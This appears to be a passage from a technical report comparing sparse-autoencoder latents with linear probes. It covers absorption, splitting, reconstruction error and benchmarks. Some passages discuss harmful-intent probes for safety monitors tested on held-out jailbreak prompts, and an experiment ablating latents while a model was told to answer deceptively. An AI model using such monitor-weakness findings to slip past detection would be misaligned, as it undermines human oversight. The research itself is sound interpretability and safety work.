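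The comparison is uneven because the supervised methods with several directions use the concept's average activation as their offset, while the latents start at zero. When Appapogu and colleagues removed the offset from these supervised methods, the methods' scores fell on all four models. On Gemma 3 1B, even random directions with this offset beat the latents by 0.40, so much of the latents' deficit there may come from starting at zero. Random directions did badly on the other three models, so the choice of directions mattered too.

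For the days of the week, the team also fitted a curve through each day's average activation. The curve scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.79 for the linear probe's directions and 1.31 for the latents, but on Llama 3.1 8B it scored below the probe's directions. None of these scores measures how well the latents would detect a day or an animal. A latent can fire reliably on a concept even if adding its decoder direction is a poor way to make the model write about that concept.

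### Why did the raw probe work on new prompts?

The raw probe for harmful intent stayed nearly perfect when the prompts changed. If it had learned an accidental mixture of cues, some of those cues should have failed on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues trained the probe with four jailbreaks and tested it with two others. They also changed the innocent requests built around harmful text. The training requests were to count the text's words or ignore it as one item in a list, and the test requests were to repeat it in capitals or find synonyms for its key words.

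A defender of this view can reply that the new prompts were too similar to the old ones. The harmful requests in the test came from AdvBench, another collection written to test whether models refuse, and may be phrased similarly to those in HarmBench. The three-feature example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also shows how a probe can work perfectly until features occur in an unfamiliar combination. Both points are reasons for caution about how the probe would do on prompts from another source, but neither explains why the latents lost accuracy on this one.

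A better reply is that the probe may combine real parts of harmful intent, which occur together wherever people ask for harmful things. The probe would then generalise even if the model had no single feature for intent. But if a dictionary had a clean latent for each part, a classifier on those latents should generalise too. This defence therefore works only if there are too many parts for a group of 50 latents to cover, or if the dictionary represents some of them badly. In the second case, the gap does reveal a fault in the dictionary.

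Kantamneni and colleagues argue that even access to the model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage over ordinary probing, so a modest score for latents is weak evidence that the features are wrong. For someone who operates a safety monitor, though, the raw probe remains the right standard, because a missed harmful request has the same consequences whether the model represents intent as one concept or as sixty.

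### Decoding a concept and using it

A concept is decodable if a classifier can read it from the activation. The model uses the concept if changing that information would change what the model does. A detection score, whether for a probe or for latents, cannot show that the model uses a concept. Tiwari and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers removed the information that probes had found and measured the effect on the model. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on that information.

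Tiwari and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe, a fixed direction w from earlier work on truthfulness, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a dictionary at layer 20 first by |w · u_i|, the alignment between w and each latent's decoder column u_i, and then by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the latent would shift the model's output toward one answer or the other. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

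The team then removed sets of latents by subtracting their contributions from the activation:

a′ = a − Σ_{i∈S} f_i u_i

The model answered from a′, and the team counted how often its answer changed. Every set below has 16 latents.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.40 |
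| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents best aligned with the probe moved the probe's score about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed half as many of the model's answers. It also changed the activation more than twice as much, so the size of that change doesn't explain the weaker effect on answers. A researcher who looked only at the probe's weights would therefore select many latents that matter little to the model's answer.

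The same experiment counts against the claim that probes merely pick up incidental cues. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers changed, so the model uses something along it. Sixteen latents chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score had nearly the same effect. In this case, the probe was a good guide to what the model uses once the researchers accounted for each latent's strength.

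Removing a direction that separates true from false almost perfectly left about 82% of answers unchanged. The model may hold the information along other directions, or its preference for one answer may often be too strong for the removal to reverse. In a run on 800 statements, removing the latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model became less accurate, not more honest, so the result doesn't identify a mechanism for deception. It also comes from one model, one layer and one task.

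A similar experiment could test whether the gap for harmful intent affects the model's behavior. A researcher would take the harmful prompts that the raw probe detects and the group of latents misses, keep those that the model refuses, and remove the probe's direction from their activations. If the model then complied much more often than it did after removing a random direction of equal size, the model must have been using information that the group lacked. If it still refused, the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have relied on a cue that the model doesn't use, or the model might have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

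## Whether the missed cases are held by other latents

When a group of latents misses a case that the raw probe detects, other latents in the dictionary may still represent the concept. If so, adding them to the group would recover the case. The number needed depends on whether the dictionary has split the concept or more specific latents have absorbed parts of it.

### Same direction or mixed direction

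*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally models each process. In its model of splitting, one dictionary has a latent with value z and decoder direction d, and another dictionary replaces it with several latents that share the direction d. Each replacement has the value z on its own share of the inputs and is zero elsewhere. The shares don't overlap and together cover every input, so exactly one replacement fires wherever the original fires. An OR rule over all the replacements therefore makes the same detections as the original, and their shared direction makes them easy to find.

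Absorption involves two features, one of which implies the other. When a latent for "short" absorbs the letter S, its decoder direction includes both the word and the letter, so the reconstruction is the same as if the latent for S had also fired. Together, the two latents still cover every word that starts with S, but only the latent for S points mainly in the letter's direction.

### Four features and four latents

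Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model where they controlled every feature. They used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 when present. One general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one of the 5% features occur only when the general feature did. The general latent stopped firing on inputs with that specific feature, so it fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, though its decoder direction was still exactly right. The specific latent fired in its place, with a decoder direction that combined both features. The two unrelated latents didn't change.

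The firing rates determine how well each set of latents detects the general feature.

| Gathered set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Specific latent | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Both, with an OR rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The information is all there, and adding one latent recovers every missed case without a single false detection.

### Why training favours the hole

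Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Let g be the direction of the general feature and s the direction of the specific one, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have these weights:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | g − δs | g |
| Specific latent | s | s + δg |

When only the general feature is present, the activation is g. The general latent has the value 1, the specific latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is g. When both are present, the activation is g + s. The general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

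(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity penalty does. With the toy model's firing rates, the average total activity of the two latents is

0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20

This average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. In the proof, the specific latent's decoder column grows longer as δ increases. Many SAEs instead keep every column at length 1. The specific latent then has to fire at √2 to rebuild both features, so absorption still lowers the loss, but the average falls only to about 0.27.

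The same pattern appeared when the team trained a variant of the TopK autoencoder on twelve features. This variant has no penalty on activity but fixes the average number of latents that may fire, so silencing the general latent leaves room for another to fire, which improves the reconstruction. In this test, the specific feature accompanied the general one 60% of the time, so a general latent that was silent on all of those inputs would have a recall of only 40%.

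Absorption can also be partial. When the team let the general feature's strength vary, the general latent usually fired weakly alongside the specific one. With both features at strength 1, the general latent's value was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone. With the general feature at 0.75, the general latent did not fire. The specific latent's direction combines the two features in fixed proportions, so the general latent adds a small correction when the general feature is strong. An OR rule with a threshold of zero detects these weak activations, but one with a threshold at a quarter of the latent's normal value would miss the case where both features have strength 1.

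### Specific latents that fire outside the concept

Adding the specific latent doesn't lower precision in the main toy model because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The same is true of a latent for the word "short", which always starts with S. But a latent for poisons will fire on harmless gardening questions as well as on harmful requests, so using it to detect harmful requests would lower precision. Chanin and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption was weaker, and the general latent still fired at 0.67 when both features were present. A stronger sparsity penalty can stop it from firing at all, even when the specific feature sometimes occurs alone.

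Suppose the general latent does not fire when both features are present, and the specific feature is present in 5% of inputs. The downside of adding the specific latent then depends on how often it fires on inputs without the concept.

| Share of the specific latent's firings outside the concept | Recall without it | Recall with it | Precision with it | F1 without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
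| 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

At 50%, adding the latent barely changes F1, and at 80% it makes the detector worse. The latent still activates on the missed cases, but an OR rule that adds them also adds the false detections. A k-latent probe doesn't help if the latent has the same value on examples of the concept as on other examples and no other latent in the set distinguishes them.

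A dictionary with more latents can avoid this problem. For example, deception and Mondays sometimes occur together, but neither implies the other. The dictionary could have one latent for deception on days other than Monday, one for Mondays without deception, and one for deception on Mondays. Together, the first and third would detect all deception with no false detections. But both the dictionary and the gathered set would then need an extra latent for every such combination.

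### How quickly the set has to grow

The toy model has only one absorbing latent, but a real concept such as "starts with S" covers thousands of words, any of which could have its own latent.

Suppose 500 specific latents have each absorbed a separate 0.04% of a concept's cases. The general latent misses 20% of the cases, as in the toy model, but each added latent now recovers only 0.04%, so raising recall from 80% to 95% takes 375 more latents. If the dictionary had instead split the concept into five equal parts, a group of five latents would be enough to reach 95%.

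As in the "living room" example, labels can't be used to find latents that never fire on the labelled examples. An absorbing latent that covers 0.04% of the positives fires about once in 2,500 positive examples, so about two thirds of such latents never fire in a training set with 1,000 positives. A raw probe could still detect "short" without being trained on that word, if the letter is represented by the same direction in every word.

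### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that asked for a word's first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activation at the word itself. First letters work well for this test because the correct label is unambiguous and the model performs the task well.

In each Gemma Scope dictionary, the latent chosen for each letter was the one whose encoder row best aligned with that letter's probe, which gave 26 latents. No dictionary matched the probes' F1. Letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 caught more of the letter's words but also fired on other words. The best L0 differed between letters.

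In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction.

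This overlap might have been incidental, so the team tested whether the model uses it. They measured the model's preference for the correct letter as that letter's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" reduced this preference by more than 6, while setting any other latent to zero had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution, setting the rest of the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the model was using the letter information that latent 1085 carries.

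Absorption may also explain the uneven results of another of their experiments. They tried to change the letter the model named by setting the original letter's main latent to zero and turning on the latent for a new letter. With the best dictionaries, the model switched completely on some words but didn't change on others. If another latent encodes a word's first letter, setting the main latent to zero doesn't remove that information.

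### Counting split latents and absorbed words

Chanin and colleagues counted splits by looking for jumps in a k-latent probe's F1 as k rose. They set the threshold at 0.03, which *SAEBench* kept, and report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works about as well. In a layer 0 dictionary, F1 for the letter L rose by about 0.08 when k went from 1 to 2, because the dictionary splits L by capitalisation. No later latent raised it by as much as 0.01, and no added latent raised F1 for N by that much either.

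Many small absorbing latents would produce a nearly flat curve, so a flat curve doesn't show that the group has all it can get from the dictionary. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.80, a new latent must cover another 5% of the concept's cases to raise F1 by 0.03. A latent that covers 0.04% raises it by about 0.00025. The test therefore finds large pieces of a split concept but misses latents for single words. The curves stop at 15 latents, so they don't show whether several hundred would match the raw probe.

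The team measured absorption separately, starting with the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the split is silent. For each, they estimated how much every firing latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. Then

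absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models.

The rate is probably too low. If two latents share a word's letter information equally, the word doesn't count because neither contributes clearly more than the other. A word also doesn't count if the main latent fires at all, however weakly. The method also doesn't work beyond about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Changing the activation at the word then has little effect, even if the main latent still misses the same words.

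### The SAEBench version

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the test of the model's behaviour with a measurement along the probe's direction, so they could apply it at any layer. A latent with value f_i and decoder column u_i contributes f_i(u_i · p) along the unit probe direction p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents on a word and A the total from other latents with positive contributions. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M is less than the activation's own extent along p, then

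absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. This version includes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, which the team had found to be common in some dictionaries.

But the new score doesn't measure missed cases. If the main latents contribute 6 and other latents contribute 3, the score is 0.33, even though a main latent has fired and an OR rule with a threshold of zero would detect the word. Chanin and colleagues had described similar changes to their metric and noted that the stricter version is better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

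The benchmark's score may also overstate absorption. Its formula allows for a minimum alignment with the probe, a minimum contribution and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings effectively disable all three limits. The score therefore counts every firing latent with a positive contribution, including latents whose directions overlap slightly with the probe's for reasons unrelated to the letter. The two metrics thus have opposite biases, and neither measures the share of the gap that absorption explains.

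The studies agree that absorption is worse in wider dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that it increased for nearly every type of SAE as width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and that a higher L0 reduced it. The test uses first letters, which are an unusual kind of concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, and leaves out letters for which the probe's F1 is 0.6 or lower.

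Another test in *SAEBench* measures how completely a group of latents contains a concept. The researchers start with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a cue for profession. They set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. If the group contains everything about gender, the cue should disappear. With the same number of latents removed, most types of SAE did worse as their width increased, and this was true for groups of different sizes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting or absorption may be responsible. This fits the view that a group of fixed size covers less of a concept in a wider SAE.

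### Searching for absorption without a probe

All of these metrics need labels, because they use a supervised probe's direction to identify the cases that the main latents should have caught. A researcher with a probe can list the latents that fire on each missed case and add to the group those that contribute most along the probe's direction. Without labels, the researcher needs some other sign of absorption.

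Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. In the toy model, the general latent's encoder row has a negative component along the specific feature, but its decoder column doesn't. The specific latent includes the general feature only in its decoder column. They warn that such differences can have other causes.

Another approach compares the latents' effects. A latent for "short" and a latent for other S-words both influence what the model does with the letter S, but after full absorption they never fire on the same token. A search can set each latent in one dictionary to zero, record how the latents in a later layer's dictionary change, and look for pairs that have similar effects but never fire together. An exploratory test on Gemma 2 2B found that similarity of effects was not a reliable sign of absorption. Pairs that looked like absorption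 had some of the highest and some of the lowest similarity scores. Some high-scoring pairs fired together on newly written prompts, although they had not done so on the roughly one million prompts used in the search. The method can also pick out pairs in which neither latent has absorbed the other, such as latents for "Barack" and "Obama", which have similar effects and never fire on the same token. It also fails if the later dictionary misses the same cases as the earlier one.

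### Latents that disappear when a phrase grows

Grouping latents assumes that a latent that detects a concept in one context also detects it in others. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If latents represent separate properties, the latents that fire on an input with two features should be exactly those that fire on either feature alone.

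They began with artificial activations built from up to 100 features in 50 dimensions. Let S_i and S_j be the sets of latents that fire on features i and j separately, and S_ij the set that fires when both are present. They compared S_ij with the expected union in three ways:

recall = |S_ij ∩ (S_i ∪ S_j)| / |S_i ∪ S_j|

precision = |S_ij ∩ (S_i ∪ S_j)| / |S_ij|

Jaccard similarity = |S_ij ∩ (S_i ∪ S_j)| / |S_ij ∪ S_i ∪ S_j|

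Here, low recall means that expected latents fail to activate, and low precision means that unexpected ones activate. Either lowers the Jaccard similarity. Recall, precision and Jaccard similarity were typically between 0.8 and 1.0. Narrow dictionaries scored lowest, mainly because expected latents failed to activate. In a larger test with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the active latents reliably matched the expected union, even in some dictionaries with fewer latents than features.

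However, these features occurred independently, so none implied another. The toy model of Chanin and colleagues also worked perfectly under that condition. The result shows that an SAE's latents can stay stable when features merely add together, but it doesn't test the situation that causes absorption.

For real language models, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and added up to five adjectives to each, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They compared the latents that fired on the noun before and after each addition. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing, although they should have remained active because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with the number of adjectives. Results were broadly similar across models from the Gemma 3, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families. For TopK dictionaries, some loss is unavoidable because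 the number of firing latents is fixed, so each new one displaces another.

This experiment measures only the loss of the noun's original latents, not whether the adjective's own latents appear, so it is a narrower test than the one on artificial data. Some of the lost latents may also never have represented the noun's meaning. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after an article should stop activating when the word before "shovel" changes from "a" to "yellow".

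Bolik and colleagues think absorption is an incomplete explanation. Their Gemma dictionaries use a design meant to reduce absorption, yet showed much the same pattern as the others. This is suggestive, but the dictionaries with other designs belong to other language models, so the comparison varies both the design and the model. The team also took lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer and examined their values on the noun before the encoder's last step, which sets small and negative values to zero. About 80% of the latents had values close to zero, and few had strongly negative ones. This is compatible with absorption, because in the proof above the general latent's value before this step is exactly zero when absorption is complete.

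Latents going silent harms detection less when a group is used than when a single latent is used. If each of five latents had an independent 40% chance of going silent, an OR rule would miss the concept only about 1% of the time. The losses are probably not independent, since the same change of context affects every latent in the group. The study measures no detection scores, so it doesn't show how often a whole group fails, but it does give a reason to test a group on phrases that differ from the ones used to select it.

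### Misses that no other latent explains

Absorption can't account for every missed case. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* builds a group of latents for each letter and counts the group as firing when any of its latents fires. Each group starts with the latent best aligned with the letter's probe, then adds up to ten more from the 20 best aligned, each only if it raises the group's F1 by more than 0.03. Absorption again increased as dictionaries became wider and sparser. But in ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the groups fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and the study found no other latent that had absorbed the missed words.

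*HiPACE* (2026) describes one way this could happen. It uses the word absorption for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a latent for a general concept replaces the latents for specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present at once, and each is the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length α. A dictionary can fire k specific latents and rebuild everything, or fire one latent for fruit and leave the specific parts in the error. If each firing latent costs λ, the specific latents cost kλ and the single latent costs λ + kα². The costs are equal at the value of λ that *HiPACE* derives:

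λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Above λ_c, the single latent gives a lower loss. With α = 0.5, λ_c is 0.50 for two kinds of fruit and about 0.31 for five. A dictionary with only this single latent for fruit can still detect fruit perfectly, but no group of its latents can detect bananas specifically, because none of them distinguishes a banana from a pear. The formula gives no finite λ_c when k = 1, so this mechanism doesn't apply to specific features that occur one at a time, such as the word "short".

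The letter result could also mean that many latents each hold a small part of the letter's direction on the missed words, too little for any one of them to count as absorbing it. A probe trained on the full reconstruction could still detect the letter by adding those parts together.

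## Whether the dictionary has lost the information

Adding latents to a group can only recover information that some latent carries. The latents can miss a concept, or some of its cases, in three ways. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept. It may have one whose value stays below the threshold for firing. Or a broader latent may fire and leave the concept's own direction in the reconstruction error, as when a single latent for fruit fires for both bananas and pears.

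A latent can stay below its threshold on a case that its decoder direction fits exactly, because an SAE's encoder computes every latent's value in one step. Sparse coding instead runs a separate search for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the one-step computation can return a worse combination of latents than a search would, a shortfall called the amortization gap.

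If e is the error a − â, the raw probe's score separates into two parts:

w · a + b = (w · â + b) + w · e

The latents supply only the first part. If most of the concept's signal is in w · e, and the latents' values do not reflect it in some other form, no choice of latents can recover it.

### Harmful intent after reconstruction

Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to see whether a dictionary had kept the information about harmful intent. The table gives the score of the probe trained on raw activations minus the score of the probe trained on reconstructions. The scores are presumably AUC, since the paper uses that measure for the raw-activation probe.

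| Dictionary | Training prompts | Test prompts from the same sources | Prompts from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUC is negligible on familiar prompts. On new prompts, the loss is 27 times what it was on familiar ones for the original dictionary and 16 times for the fine-tuned one. The raw probe's AUC on new prompts was about 0.999, so the reconstruction probes scored about 0.95 for the original dictionary and 0.96 for the fine-tuned one. If scores are normally distributed, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, as in the earlier example, would detect roughly half of harmful prompts instead of 98%.

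The comparison rules out most other reasons a group of latents might do badly. It doesn't require selecting latents, and both probes have one weight per coordinate and learn from the same labels. Splitting and absorption alone can't explain the drop, because the reconstruction adds up the contributions of every latent that fires.

The drop still doesn't prove that the information about the new prompts is gone. Training fits a new direction w to the reconstructed activations. If the dictionary weakens the true signal but keeps the spurious cues at full strength, the new probe will rely more on the cues and fail when they change, although a better direction might have worked. A researcher could check this by training another probe on reconstructions of some of the new prompts and testing it on the rest. A score near 0.999 would mean that the dictionary had kept the information and the probe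 had learned the wrong direction from the original training prompts, while a score near 0.95 would mean that a linear probe can no longer recover the information. Smith and colleagues conclude that the dictionary discards relevant information. That is the simpler explanation, but their results are consistent with either one.

Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between latents and the raw probe, but it reduced the drop on new prompts by only about a fifth. If both figures are reliable, fine-tuning helped mostly by gathering the concept into fewer latents, and less by preserving more of the activation. But the team's measurements were noisy, so a difference of 0.009 may not mean much.

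### Why a small error can remove a whole concept

An SAE's training loss averages the reconstruction error over all activations. If a feature is present in a share p of them with strength x, and its direction is perpendicular to the others, leaving it out raises the average squared error by

p · x²

Suppose a concept is present in one token in 10,000 and, when present, accounts for 5% of the activation's squared length. Omitting it adds 0.0005% of the average squared length to the average squared error. A dictionary that reconstructed everything else perfectly would explain more than 99.999% of the variance and contain no information about the concept.

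Training may favour this outcome. Suppose the dictionary has one spare latent, which could represent either the rare concept or a faint feature that is present in 1% of tokens, where it accounts for 0.1% of the squared length. Using the latent for the faint feature reduces the average error by 0.001%, twice as much as using it for the rare concept. A linear probe avoids this competition because it is trained on labels that identify the concept's direction, however little variance that direction explains.

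Rarity alone may not explain the loss for harmful intent, though, because adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The first detailed study of this error dates from October 2024. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, which separates the error into a linear part and a remainder n:

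e = Ba + n

The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. The figure would have been near zero if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. Engels and colleagues infer that the activations contain large subspaces that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn. They also found that the predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. It would have been near 1 if B only corrected for reconstructions being about 10% too short.

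The effect on a probe depends on how far the dictionary shrinks the concept's direction. Since â = a − e,

â = (I − B)a − n

where I is the identity matrix. If reconstruction halves the activation's extent along the concept's direction, a reconstruction probe can double its weight there and recover the raw probe's score. Doing so also doubles whatever part of n lies along that direction. If only a tenth of the signal remains, the probe has to multiply it by ten, and the noise with it. A linear probe has nothing to amplify only when the dictionary removes the direction entirely. This means that a concept can lie partly in the error without being lost, which fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues that a classifier trained on the error did about as well as one trained on the latents.

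To test whether the two parts of the error differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the remainder, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These modest differences suggest that the linear part contains more features that the first dictionary had not yet learned.

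In the middle layers studied, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had a smaller linear part of the error, while the rest of the error stayed roughly constant. These layers included layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which Smith and colleagues used in the chat version of that model. If the pattern continues, widening the dictionary will recover some missing features but leave some error that width does not reduce.

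The reconstruction error also varies across inputs. A linear function of the activation predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and wide dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. If a concept tends to occur on those tokens, the dictionary could lose far more information about it than the average error suggests.

Engels and colleagues also measured how much of the error comes from the encoder's choice of latents. They kept the decoder directions fixed and chose the latents for each activation with a search called gradient pursuit, keeping the number that fire the same. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. Latents that should fire but don't therefore explain little of the total error at this layer. They could still explain many of the misses for one rare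 concept, because a rare concept adds little to the total error even when it is missing entirely.

Later work suggests that a dictionary could have learned some of the missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with dictionaries trained for clinical text. The specialised ones left a smaller reconstruction error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The paper interprets this to mean that a broad dictionary uses its capacity elsewhere and leaves out linear features of the domain that it could have represented. Chat data gave a smaller improvement in the harmful-intent study, but the two results are not directly comparable because that study measured one concept and the clinical comparison measured variance.

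None of these figures measures the share of concepts lost. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities with different denominators, including unexplained variance and the share of influence that passes through error terms in traces of how a model produces its output. A dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained may have lost all of a given concept or none of it, and the only way to find out is to test for that concept.

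### A test with 16,384 known features

Latents for a concept can do badly in a real model for reasons other than a faulty dictionary. The model may not represent the concept along one direction, the labels may be wrong, or the probe may be using a mixture of cues. For this reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* called for probing studies on toy models. According to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), earlier tests on artificial data with known features found substantial failures to recover those features, and it is still unclear when recovery succeeds.

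*SynthSAEBench* is a much larger test of this kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each of 16,384 features a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space and built every activation as a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, plus a constant offset. Each activation contains 34 features on average, and individual features were meant to appear in anywhere from 0.05% to 40% of activations. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature occurs only together with its more general parent, which is the condition that produces absorption. The team estimates that the directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

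The team trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. The best type of dictionary had a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes had a mean F1 of 0.974 and a mean AUC of 0.9999.

In this setting the features are linear, the labels are exact and the probe needs no accidental cue, so none of the three explanations applies. A linear classifier could recover the information from the activations, but the latents still made more errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the design and training of SAEs are the bottleneck. When latents do worse than a probe in a real model, the cause therefore need not be a violation of these assumptions, although the result doesn't show that real models satisfy them.

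The dictionary's small size may explain the gap. There are four times as many features as latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent, and training rewards latents that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they believe that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if the dictionary had enough latents for every feature.

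Part of the difference of about 0.09 between the two F1 scores may also come from averaging over different features.

| | Dictionary | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| What the average covers | All 4,096 latents, each scored on the feature closest to its decoder direction | The 4,096 most frequent features |
| A feature that no latent matches | Left out of the average | Counted if it is frequent enough |
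| A feature that several latents match | Counted several times | Counted once |
| Threshold | Zero for every latent | The best of 499 values for each feature, chosen on validation data |

Some of these differences favour the dictionary. A feature the dictionary has lost completely never lowers the dictionary's average, because no latent is matched to that feature. Tuning only the probes' thresholds favours the probes, since a latent that fires faintly on interference from other features might score much better with a threshold above zero. A fairer comparison would use the same features for both methods and tune the thresholds for both.

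The benchmark scores latents one at a time, so some of the errors may come from absorption, and grouping latents with an OR rule would correct those. Grouping can't recover a feature that the whole dictionary has dropped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report probes only on the original activations, so their results don't show how many errors have each cause. Training the same probes on the reconstructions would show how much worse a linear classifier does on each known feature.

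### Better reconstruction, worse latents

The best reconstruction and the best latents came from different dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs, with L0 between 15 and 45. Two of them, the standard SAE with a penalty on total activity and the JumpReLU SAE, appeared earlier in this report. The other three work as follows.

- BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations, so the number of firing latents can vary from one activation to the next.
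- Matryoshka SAEs have nested groups of latents, here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096, and each group has to reconstruct the activation alone. This encourages the dictionary to put general features in the smallest group.
- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

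The Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 and matched the true directions most closely, but its reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came between them and were nearly equal. Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit kept the same order when the team varied the correlations between features, the features' frequencies and the depth of the trees.

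The team then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more and are harder to detect. In this condition, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its F1 and its match to the true directions fell. It used chance overlaps between directions to rebuild activations more closely without identifying the features present. Replacing the encoder's shortcut with a more thorough search like this one may therefore reduce the error without recovering silent latents.

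Reconstruction error is a poor predictor of the gap in detection performance between a group of latents and the probe. A dictionary with a small error may spread a feature across latents that each also respond to other things, while one with a larger error may lose some features but represent others with latents that respond to little else.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so some misses in sparse dictionaries come from latents that would fire if the dictionary allowed more to be active. As the team made each feature's strength vary more, F1 eventually fell for every design. Weak cases of a feature are hard to tell apart from interference, so a threshold high enough to exclude the interference also excludes them.

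### Loss and fragmentation in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* provides one of the clearest measurements that separate loss from fragmentation. The model, PolarBERT, estimates a neutrino's direction from pulses of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The probe with an AUC of 0.925 distinguished events with large errors in the estimated direction from events with small ones. These errors are unrelated to the SAE's error.

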